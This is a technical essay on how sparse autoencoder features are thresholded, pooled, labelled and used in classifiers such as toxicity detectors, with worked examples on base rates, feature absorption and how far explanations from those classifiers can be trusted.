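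The choice between sum, maximum and mean makes no difference at a cut-off of zero. SAE activations are never negative, so all three are above zero exactly when the feature fires on at least one token. The choice matters when the cut-off is higher, as in Gallifant and colleagues' formula.

### A cut-off of 1 and a cut-off of zero

Their formula adds up a feature's activations over the text and counts the feature as on if the sum is greater than 1:

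$$x_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t z_{t,i} > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The paper's prose instead gives the cut-off as "above zero". The version published at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, keeps both the formula and this wording. Its diagram of the method also gives the cut-off as 1, so the reported results probably used 1.

Under the formula, the feature is on for comment A and off for comment B, although B contains an activation three times as strong as any in A. Under the "above zero" rule, it is on for both. Gallifant and colleagues write that binarization highlights "only the most salient SAE activations" by removing weaker ones. A cut-off on individual activations would do this, but with a cut-off on the sum, enough weak activations can still turn the feature on.

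The same group had described binarization differently in an earlier post, *Are SAE Features from the Base Model Still Meaningful to LLaVA?* (2024). Chen, Gallifant and colleagues wrote there that they capped feature values to show only whether a feature was active. If the cap is 1, a sum of 1.2 becomes 1, but sums of 0.3 and 0.9 keep their values, so a classifier trained on capped values can still distinguish a weakly active feature from a moderately active one.

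The two rules in the later paper disagree about a text only when the sum is above zero but no higher than 1. In a JumpReLU SAE, every firing exceeds the feature's encoder threshold $\theta$, so $n$ firings add up to more than $n\theta$. If $n\theta$ is at least 1, the sum must be greater than 1 and both rules count the feature as on. They can therefore disagree only when

$$0 < n < \frac{1}{\theta}.$$

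With a threshold of 0.3, the rules can disagree on texts with one, two or three firings. With a threshold of 1 or more, they always agree, because a single firing is enough to pass the cut-off.

The discrepancy might not affect Gallifant and colleagues' text classifiers, which use JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. That depends on whether every feature's threshold is at least 1 in all 18 combinations of model, layer and dictionary size that they tested. Anyone can check this by finding the smallest threshold in each published SAE. The same argument does not cover the dolphin photographs and similar examples, because the group used ReLU SAEs for those, which have no such threshold. A feature in a ReLU SAE can fire any number of times without the sum exceeding 1.

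If the rules disagree, "off" means something different under each. Under the "above zero" rule, it means that the feature fired nowhere in the comment. Under the formula, the feature may have fired on "idiot" at 0.9 and still count as off. Someone who took this "off" as evidence that the insults feature played no part in the language model's answer would miss a firing that the analyst had discarded.

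### Longer texts turn on more features

Counting any firing as "on" has a different problem, which is that a longer text gives a feature more chances to fire. Suppose a feature fires by accident on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently at each one. The probability that it fires at least once in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the feature is on in about 5% of 50-token texts and 39% of 500-token texts, even though its error rate per token is the same in both.

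This can change how strongly an active feature indicates what a text contains. Suppose 10% of comments contain an insult, and the insults feature always fires on those but also fires by accident on 0.1% of tokens. Among comments where the feature is on, about 69% of those with 50 tokens contain an insult, compared with only 22% of those with 500 tokens.

Real firings are not independent. A feature for cooking may fire many times in one recipe and nowhere else, so it is on in fewer texts than the formula predicts from its average rate. If accidental firings at the same overall rate always came in bursts of five, about 10% of 500-token texts would contain at least one firing, compared with 39% if firings were independent.

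The effect also makes the list of active features much longer. When 100 of 16,384 features are active on each token, the average feature fires on 0.6% of tokens. If every feature fired independently at this rate, 26% of the dictionary would be active in a 50-token text and 95% in a 500-token text. The true figures are lower because features fire at unequal rates and in clusters. Even so, 100 active features per token can become thousands for a document.

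Images raise the same issue, because models turn each one into many tokens. Chen and colleagues used 576 tokens per image, so a feature that fires by accident on 0.1% of tokens would be on in 44% of images. They removed features that occurred in more than 1,000 images of a 10,000-image dataset, which had 100 images for each of 100 labels. If any firing counts as an occurrence, this filter would remove that feature but keep one that fires by accident on 0.01% of tokens. The remaining feature would be on in about 560 images, far more than the 100 that share any one label.

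Requiring the sum to exceed 1 reduces the problem for weak firings, but only in shorter texts. Suppose each accidental firing has an activation of 0.3, so a text needs four of them to pass. If 0.1% of tokens cause such a firing, about 0.2% of 500-token texts would pass, but 73% of 5,000-token texts would. Requiring the maximum to exceed 1 would exclude these firings at any text length, because none reaches 1 on its own. Strong accidental firings would still pass, and a longer text would be more likely to contain one.

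Text length can also make an explanation of the added classifier misleading. If toxic comments in the training data are longer than harmless ones, features unrelated to toxicity will be on more often in the toxic ones, and the logistic regression may give them positive weights. Suppose it gives a positive weight to a feature labeled "cooking". It would be true that this feature raised the estimated probability of toxicity, but the classifier would be using it as a rough measure of length. To check for this, an analyst can compare toxic and harmless comments of similar length, or add the number of tokens as an input to the classifier and see whether the feature's weight shrinks.

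### How published studies choose a cut-off

Using one cut-off for all features assumes that their activations are on comparable scales. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its features' maximum activations "span several orders of magnitude". To handle this, it divides each feature by its root-mean-square value over the training texts, then keeps the strengths instead of binarizing them. Zeros stay zero because the method does not subtract an average.

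In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found a similarly wide range in SAEs for GPT-2. They rejected a constant cut-off because one feature might never exceed it while another almost always did. Instead, they count a feature as active on a token if its activation is at least 20% of its maximum over 17.5 million tokens. Unlike a fixed cut-off of 1, this rule gives the same result if the feature is rescaled.

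The researchers needed to decide whether each feature was active, yes or no, to measure how features in neighbouring layers fire together. For example, a feature with a label about Estonia was active almost only when two features in the previous layer, both with labels about places in the Baltic region, were active too. They counted a feature as active only above 20% of its maximum activation, so a weak firing of the Estonia feature without the other two would not count against this finding. For a plot elsewhere in the paper, they used a threshold of only 0.1% of the maximum.

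Setting the cut-off at a share of a feature's maximum activation makes the strongest activation the reference for all the others, so one extreme token can move the cut-off. At 20% of the maximum, a feature with a maximum of 10 has a cut-off of 2, and an activation of 5 counts as on. If a larger sample contains one token with an activation of 40, the cut-off rises to 8 and the same activation of 5 counts as off. Adding text can raise the maximum but never lower it, so "20% of the maximum" defines a cut-off only for a specified sample. In a JumpReLU SAE, the rule may also have no effect. With an encoder threshold of 0.5 and a maximum of 2, the cut-off is 0.4, which every nonzero activation already exceeds.

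Tjuatja and Neubig use a share of the maximum activation to choose examples for labeling. They take the 50 words with the highest activations for each feature, then keep those in the top 75% or above 25% of the highest activation. A word needs to meet only one condition, so an activation at 10% of the maximum can stay if it ranks high enough among the 50. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" but say they needed some cut-off to avoid treating very weak activations as representative. Their SAE takes as input a word's vector from a separate model and the probabilities that the two language models gave the word. An active feature therefore describes a type of word and how well the models predict it, but does not directly describe either model's internal activations.

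Other rules set the cut-off from the whole distribution of a feature's activations. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), which uses features to block harmful prompts, tests three such rules: a fixed quantile, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the maximum.

A quantile cut-off limits how often a feature can be on. If the cut-off is the 95th percentile of a feature's activations over all tokens, the feature is on for at most 5% of tokens. Most SAE features fire on far fewer than 5% of tokens, so their 95th percentile is zero and the rule reduces to "above zero". Features that fire more often are all on for about 5% of tokens, however common their concepts are. If the analyst computes the percentile over non-zero activations only, the rule keeps the strongest 5% of each feature's firings, which is much stricter for a rare feature.

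The rule based on the standard deviation sets the cut-off at $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\gamma$ is a number that the analyst chooses. In a simplified case, a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$. Its mean is $pa$ and its standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a firing passes only if

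$$p + \gamma\sqrt{p(1-p)} < 1, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p < \frac{1}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 3, a feature that fires at the same strength on 10% of tokens or more can never be on. Real activations vary in strength, so the strongest firings of a common feature may still count as on, but the rule favours rare features.

Using the maximum as the cut-off is stricter still. A feature is on only if its activation exceeds every value in the data used to set the cut-off, so it can be on only for new text.

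Aswal and Hudelot search over these options separately for each blocking rule and choose the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. The best value of $\gamma$ was 2.5 for one rule and 3.5 for another, so the same activation could count as on under one rule and off under the other. This is reasonable for blocking prompts, but a cut-off chosen to suit a task is not independent evidence of where a concept begins. The rule with $\gamma$ = 3.5 blocked a prompt if any of 134 selected features passed its cut-off on any token. It blocked 93% of the harmful prompts and 91% of the harmless ones. With so many features checked on every token, even a high cut-off did not prevent false alarms.

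All these rules discard an activation's strength once it passes the cut-off. Gallifant and colleagues say that binary features take less memory, act as a simple nonlinearity and select the more prominent features, and Chen and colleagues add that binarization reduces noise. These reasons apply mostly to classifiers. An explanation may need to describe an activation barely above the cut-off differently from one 50 times higher, but a binary feature does not distinguish them.

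### What a study should report

Another analyst can check a claim that a feature was active in a text if they can run the same text through the same SAE and get the same answer. To do this, they need to know the exact SAE and feature number, the encoder's rule for setting activations to zero, the pooling rule and the cut-off. If the cut-off depends on a maximum or a quantile, they also need to know which data were used to calculate it and whether those data included zeros. The order of the steps matters too, since counting tokens with activations above 1 is different from checking whether the activations add up to more than 1.

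The study should also state which tokens it included. If the analyst includes the start-of-text marker, a feature that fires on it is on in every text. Wording repeated in every prompt has the same effect. Aswal and Hudelot found a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "here" in an opening phrase they had added to every prompt.

To show how informative the activation is about the text, the study needs a comparison rate, such as how often the feature is on in texts of similar length without the concept. It should also repeat the analysis at several cut-offs, including zero. If the insults feature separates toxic from harmless comments only when the cut-off is between 0.9 and 1.1, the finding depends heavily on the choice of cut-off.

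A report on a single comment can cover most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Feature 4021 of the layer-12 SAE had a maximum activation of 2.1, on the word 'idiot'. Its encoder threshold is 0.5, and we count the feature as on if it fires on any token other than the start-of-text marker. By this rule, it is on in 3% of harmless comments with 40 to 60 tokens."

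## Input tests: what firing and silence say about a text

A report like the one on feature 4021 shows where the feature fired, but not whether the comment contains an insult. Firing is stronger evidence of an insult when the feature's precision is high, and silence is stronger evidence that there is no insult when its sensitivity is high. Both precision and sensitivity are measured against a label, which may be wrong.

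### Weak firings

Labels often come from a feature's strongest firings. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well labels fit the weaker ones. It drew on two earlier Anthropic projects. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) had shown examples from several levels of activation to the labelling model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had graded how well a label fits individual passages.

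For each of more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues collected 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that do not. In the first test, detection, a language model read the feature's label and had to pick out the passages that activate it. In the second, fuzzing, they marked some tokens in each passage, and the model had to judge whether those were the tokens that activate the feature. Of the automatic scores they compared, fuzzing agreed best with human grades, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

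Accuracy was lower on weak firings than on strong ones, and the drop was steeper for labels written only from the strongest examples. Those labels were concise and good at ruling out passages on which the feature is silent, but they missed many of its weaker firings. Labels written from the whole range of firings covered more, sometimes because they were too broad to be useful. One such broad label, for a feature in the first layer of Gemma 2, covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5.

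Quirke and colleagues examined a single feature from SmolLM2, an open language model with 135 million parameters. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fires inside Python documentation strings. In the lowest 30%, it also fires in a variety of texts unrelated to code.

Binarizing activations at a cut-off of zero turns both a strong firing in a Python file and a weak one in a news report into 1, although only the first fits the label. A higher cut-off would remove the weak firings, including any that fit the label.

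### Features trained to be on or off

Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs with activations of only 0 or 1, rather than binarizing features after training, hoping to prevent weak activations from carrying unrelated information. They did the same with transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but learn to predict the output of a language model component from its input. In most of their experiments, the encoder applied TopK and then replaced every positive value with 1. For each trained network, they labelled 400 features and scored the labels with detection and fuzzing, using 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not.

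On SmolLM2, the labels of binary transcoder features scored as well as or better than those of ordinary ones when every feature counted equally. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires, the labels of ordinary features scored slightly higher, because some binary features fire extremely often and fit no description. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%.

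An invented example shows how much the weighting can matter. Take 99 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have a label score of 0.9, and one feature that fires on 50% of tokens and has a score of 0.5. The average feature scores 0.90. But the last feature produces most of the firings, so the average firing scores only

$$\frac{99 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{99 \times 0.001 + 0.5} \approx 0.57.$$

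Each entry in a list of the features active on a token is a firing, so the weighted score better describes what a reader of the list will see.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the uninterpretable information from weak activations into these high-frequency features. If so, forcing features to be on or off doesn't remove the problem. They suspect that some polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, but say they cannot prove it. But in a single training run on a larger SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features kept their lead even after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing. Binary networks reconstructed activations less accurately, however, and damaged the language model's predictions more when they replaced the original component. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend them for most purposes.

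The same study checked whether features with good labels matter more to the language model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings. They then set each group to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Almost every group had the same effect, and only two groups with very high scores had a larger one. Across most of the range of scores, a label's accuracy therefore did not indicate how much the model's predictions relied on the feature.

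### When a feature stays silent

One binary feature in that study had perfect scores for both detection and fuzzing. Its label describes the verb "search" and its variants, and the feature fires on words such as "searching", "looking" and "quest". But Quirke and colleagues read the passages closely and found other instances of these words where the feature did not fire.

The test had missed these because it used random passages as its non-firing examples. Suppose a concept occurs in 0.1% of passages, and a feature fires on only a fifth of those and on nothing else. All 50 firing passages in the test will fit the label. The missed passages make up 0.08% of all passages, so a random sample of 50 non-firing passages contains one only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of tests, a scorer that applies the label correctly makes no mistakes, so the feature gets a perfect score despite a sensitivity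 of 0.2. To detect the low sensitivity, the test would need non-firing passages that resemble the firing ones.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) started with 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million. For each one, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which the feature fires and had it write ten more with the same property. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fired.

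GPT-4.1-mini wrote the passages without the feature's label. If it had used a label and the feature had stayed inactive, the label could have been wrong. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general.

Most features did well. But among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues then checked whether flaws in the generated passages explained the low sensitivity. Human raters compared passages with text known to activate a feature, without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the known text, compared with 83% of passages that did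 activate it.

With ten passages per feature, some low scores will be due to chance. If passages are independent, a feature that fires on 80% of lookalikes has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, but less than one chance in 10,000 of scoring 0.2 or less. The 23 lowest-scoring features are therefore stronger evidence than the 82 as a whole.

The study probably left out some of the hardest cases. It excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or that often stopped firing when their passages were cut to about 20 tokens, which left 2,061 of the 10,000. Features that depend on a long context, which might include many of interest to a moderator, were the least likely to be kept.

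Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

These figures measure how reliably a feature fires on texts like its own examples, which is narrower than how reliably it detects the concept in its label. If all the examples for an "insults" feature contain the word "idiot", the new passages will probably contain it too, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 by this measure while missing every other insult.

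### Absorption

A feature can also stay silent on text that contains its concept because a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It happens when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child.

To see why training favours absorption, let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and the child. The token "sand" has the activation vector $p$, and "short" has $p + c$. One dictionary has the decoder directions $p$ and $c$. Another has $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so the child feature's decoder direction includes the parent's direction as well.

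| Token | Vector | First dictionary: parent, child | Second dictionary: parent, child |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | $p$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | $p + c$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both tokens exactly. On "short", the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $1.41\lambda$ for the second. With a penalty on the number of active features, the difference is larger, $2\lambda$ against $\lambda$. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although its parent feature is inactive on a word that starts with S. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern if the parent's encoder row is $p - c$, which gives a score of 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

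Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in a small SAE trained on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one concept (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present.

They then looked for the effect in Gemma 2, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but feature 1085 did, as it does on variants of that word. Feature 1085's decoder direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does, but feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

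An ablation confirmed that the model was using this contribution. Removing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed all of feature 1085 except its "starts with S" part, the effect was no longer significant. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S even though the feature that seemed to represent this was off.

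They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active features was not enough to prevent it.

The same could happen to an "insults" feature. If the dictionary also has a feature for the word "idiot", the general feature may be silent on "idiot" and fire only on other insults. In a long comment with several insults, pooling would hide the gap, because the general feature would fire on one of the other words. In the comment "You are an idiot", "insults" would be recorded as off. An added classifier could still flag the comment by giving weight to the "idiot" feature, but a moderator who checked only the "insults" feature would conclude that there was no insult.

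### Too few or too many active features

The number of active features per token also affects whether a feature errs by firing or by staying silent. In the first-letter task, features tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. A stricter limit on active features would have this effect if it mainly removed weak firings. But *Sparse but Wrong* argues that the limit can change the concepts the features represent.

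Its simplest experiment uses five artificial concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two are present on average. The fifth tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five concepts correctly. The researchers then started a second SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active features. Four of its features each picked up a share of the fifth concept. If the fifth concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the share was negative.

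Mixing concepts in one feature lowers the SAE's reconstruction error when it can't activate a separate feature for every concept present. If two concepts often occur together, a feature for one can account for some of the other without another feature being active. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary, and a comparison based on reconstruction would favour the wrong SAE.

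Too many active features also caused mixing, but less than too few did. With 18 instead of 11, the SAE still learned many concepts correctly, whereas with five, mixing affected every feature.

Mixing can cause false firings at any cut-off. Suppose insults often address someone directly, and the encoder row of the "insults" feature includes 0.3 of the direction for second-person address. If the feature's encoder threshold is 0.5, a polite letter with second-person address at strength 2 scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the feature fires.

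In a real language model, nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating the right number from the decoder, since the directions of mixed features overlap more. In Gemma 2, this estimate matched the sparsity at which small classifiers trained on SAE features performed best. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have too few active features. This conclusion assumes that Gemma's activations are built from separate directions, as the artificial ones were.

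### Features for reasoning, or for the word "wait"

A feature can respond consistently to something other than what its label describes, often a particular word. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They attribute this to the training data, in which short, common phrases appear far more often than anything that depends on a long context. If the "insults" feature actually detects the word "idiot", its label may look right for a long time, until the feature fires on a comment that mentions the novel *The Idiot*.

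The difference matters most for abstract labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seem to track reasoning. Other researchers had found such features by comparing ordinary texts with texts in which a model works through a problem step by step, then picking the features whose activations differ most. But step-by-step texts also contain more words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds to those words would pass the same test.

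They first give a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified model, the activation vector for a reasoning text has two parts. The first is a cue, such as the presence of the word "wait", with strength $a$ along one direction. The second has typical length $b$ and is spread randomly over many other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. When the decoder directions are perpendicular, L1 shrinkage subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each component and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

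For example, let $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and spread the second part over 100 directions. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75. Each of the other components is typically 0.1 in size, below the 0.25 needed to stay nonzero, so about 99% of them become zero. Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much of the second part remains, which here is 1.4% of its squared length. The two parts were equally large in the original vector, but the sparse code consists almost entirely of the cue. Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, because the model leaves out how SAEs are trained and assumes that reasoning is spread out in this way.

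Their experiments covered 22 configurations of language model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each configuration, they measured every feature's maximum activation on each text and selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. For each of these features, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into the ordinary texts. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the configuration.

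That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 configurations that the main paper breaks down, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. For at least those features, a few words produced much of the activation without any reasoning.

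Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to test 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what it detected, then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three of each. A non-reasoning text counted only if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, so weak firings cannot explain these results. A paraphrase counted only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

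None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others on formal openings such as "We are given".

This is good evidence against labelling any of these features simply "reasoning". It is weaker evidence about how often such a label would mislead someone in practice, because Gemini was used to search specifically for exceptions. A feature could fire correctly on 95% of ordinary texts and still fail after ten rounds of such a search. The main experiments also ran the search only on candidate reasoning features, so they do not show how a feature with an uncontroversial label would have done.

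Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by differences in activation. They do not rule out that some features mix verbal cues with aspects of reasoning, or that a model represents reasoning across many features or nonlinearly.

### Checking automatic labels

Researchers usually have a language model write a label and the same model or another one score it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that brings people back into this process. Three interpretability researchers used it to inspect a 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2. For each feature, they saw examples from four levels of activation, labels from three language models and the labels' scores.

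Kim and colleagues sorted features into five categories: features that are well explained, features whose labels miss a pattern in the spelling, features whose labels miss a pattern in the context, features with no coherent pattern (which they call noisy activation), and pairs of features that divide one concept between them arbitrarily.

Pairs of features show why it isn't enough to check one at a time. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another fired only on "state". Each label looked accurate by itself, and one researcher noticed the problem only by comparing the two features.

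Such pairs were rare in the results, affecting between 18 and 57 features. However, by default the tool compares only features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the "short" feature had a similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, so the tool might miss a pair like that.

Automatic scores were bad at finding noisy features. Kim and colleagues made a reference set of 233 features, and a rule based on score thresholds classified 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The rule correctly identified only 10% of them, while the three researchers identified 67% to 87%. The reference set is itself a judgement by one of the paper's authors, who had help from a language model. But the comparison suggests that a feature with no clear meaning can still get a good automatic score.

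The study is less informative about how common noisy features are. Each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their choices labelled the rest. The resulting labels put 43% to 46% of the whole dictionary in the noisy category. But the classifier did poorly on the reference set, where its F1 score averaged 0.23 to 0.29 over the five categories, against 0.60 to 0.65 for the labels given by hand. The features inspected by hand don't give a reliable estimate either, because the tool was designed to select many that were hard to classify.

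### Rare concepts

Even with a correct label and low error rates, most firings can be false if the concept is rare. Let $s$ be a feature's sensitivity, $f$ the share of texts without the concept on which it fires, and $b$ the share of all texts that contain the concept. The feature's precision is then

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a feature detects threats of violence with a sensitivity of 0.8 and fires on 1% of texts without a threat. If 0.1% of texts contain a threat, then in 100,000 texts the feature fires on 80 of the 100 with a threat and 999 of the 99,900 without one. Only 80 of its 1,079 firings, or about 7%, are correct.

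| Texts containing the concept | Chance it is present if the feature fires | Chance it is present if the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 99% | 17% |

The feature is the same in every row. Its precision is 99% when half of the texts contain the concept, as in many test sets, so a result from such a set is a poor guide to how the feature performs on a forum where threats are rare. Silence is weaker evidence that the concept is absent when the concept is more common. When half of the texts contain a threat, one in six of the texts on which the feature is silent still contains one.

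At the lowest rate, where 0.1% of comments contain a threat, a firing raises the probability of a threat to 7%. That may be enough to send the comment to a moderator, but stating that it contains a threat would be wrong 13 times out of 14.

At this rate, at least half of the firings can be correct only if the feature fires on no more than 0.08% of the texts without a threat, or about one in 1,250. A small test cannot show that false firings are this rare. A feature that fires on 1% of texts without a threat still has a 37% chance of not firing on any of 100 such texts.

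## Prediction tests: classifiers built on features

A comment can be toxic because of an insult, a threat or a slur, so one feature is rarely enough to predict a moderator's verdict. Analysts therefore train a classifier on many features. Gallifant and colleagues relied on such classifiers when they proposed binary features, and their claim about explaining decisions is best supported when the classifier itself makes the decision.

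### How well binary features classify text

They tested three versions of Gemma 2: base models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B), and a version of the 9B model trained to follow instructions (9B-IT). From each model they took an early, a middle and a late layer. At each layer they used two Gemma Scope SAEs, one with about 16,000 features and a larger one with 65,000 for the 2B model or 131,000 for the 9B models. They trained only a logistic regression themselves, with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by penalizing the sum of their squares. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the texts and testing on the remaining fifth, until each fifth had been tested once.

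Most of the tasks concerned safety, such as detecting toxic comments, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The first baseline, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. The second was a linear classifier on the language model's raw activations at the last token.

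Classifiers built on SAE features scored above 0.8, and above 0.85 on average for the two larger models. Middle layers scored slightly higher than early and late ones. Summing each feature over all tokens and then binarizing beat both baselines. But when Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token, binarizing could lower the score, and the version without it sometimes scored slightly higher than all the others. Larger dictionaries gave lower scores, and the drop was steepest without binarization. The paper shows these comparisons as plots and links to a spreadsheet with the full scores.

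Binarization may help partly because it puts every feature on the same scale. An L2 penalty falls more heavily on features with small activations, because they need larger weights to have the same influence. Dividing each feature by its typical size would do much the same as binarization without discarding how strongly the feature is active.

The comparison with raw activations is uneven because the baseline uses activations from one token, while the SAE features cover the whole text. The features' lead over TF-IDF is more convincing in this respect, since TF-IDF also covers every word. The plotted activation baseline is also an average over all three models, so it does not show how the 9B model's features compare with that model's activations.

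The advantage of SAE features over raw activations is unclear for multilingual toxicity. Gallifant and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for binary features and 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations across training sets of different sizes. But one of their tables compares the two methods for both 9B models, at three layers, on original and translated comments. In those twelve comparisons, SAE features scored between 0.013 lower and 0.014 higher than raw activations, with an average difference of less than 0.001.

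They also tried a much smaller set of features. For each feature they computed the difference between its mean activation on toxic and on harmless comments,

$$d_i = \left|\,\overline{F_i}^{\text{ toxic}} - \overline{F_i}^{\text{ harmless}}\right|,$$

and kept the 10, 20 or 50 features with the largest differences. The full set of features reached higher peak scores. On average, though, they report that this mean-difference selection did better and varied less. Results differed by layer. In 9B-IT on original comments, the top 50 features scored 0.77 at layer 31, compared with 0.75 for the full set, but 0.74 at layer 20, compared with 0.78. For anyone who wants an explanation, 50 features at about the same accuracy are a better starting point than 131,000.

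### What the classifier's sum explains

Suppose the trained classifier has a bias of −1.2, and two features fire on a comment: "insults", with a weight of 2.0, and "second person", with a weight of 0.7. The classifier adds these up to get the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the comment is toxic divided by the probability that it is not:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.2 + 2.0 + 0.7 = 1.5, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82.$$

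Each active feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The starting odds are $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.30 to 1. The insults feature multiplies them by 7.4 and the second-person feature by 2.0, which gives 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82. Without the insults feature, the probability falls to 0.38.

This explains the added classifier as well as any explanation could. Binary features also keep the explanation short, because each feature contributes either its whole weight or nothing, so the reader does not need to know what an activation of 3.7 means.

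A list of active features can still leave out the decisive one. Suppose the classifier also has a feature for friendly greetings, with a weight of −2.0, that fires on 80% of comments but not on this one. The feature adds nothing to the sum, but if it had fired, the probability would have been 0.38 and the classifier would not have flagged the comment. An explanation that compares this comment with a typical one should therefore mention the missing greeting.

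### Different weights, same verdicts

The arithmetic explains one trained classifier, but other classifiers may make the same predictions with different weights. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for the word "idiot", and in the training data it fires on exactly the same comments as the insults feature. Then only the total of the two weights affects the predictions. The table shows three ways to divide a total of 2.0, with the second-person feature on throughout.

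| Weight of "insults" | Weight of "idiot" | Probability if both fire | Probability if only "insults" fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

All three classifiers fit the training data equally well. Their explanations differ for a comment on which both features fire, and each is correct for its own classifier. Their predictions also differ for a new comment that contains a different insult.

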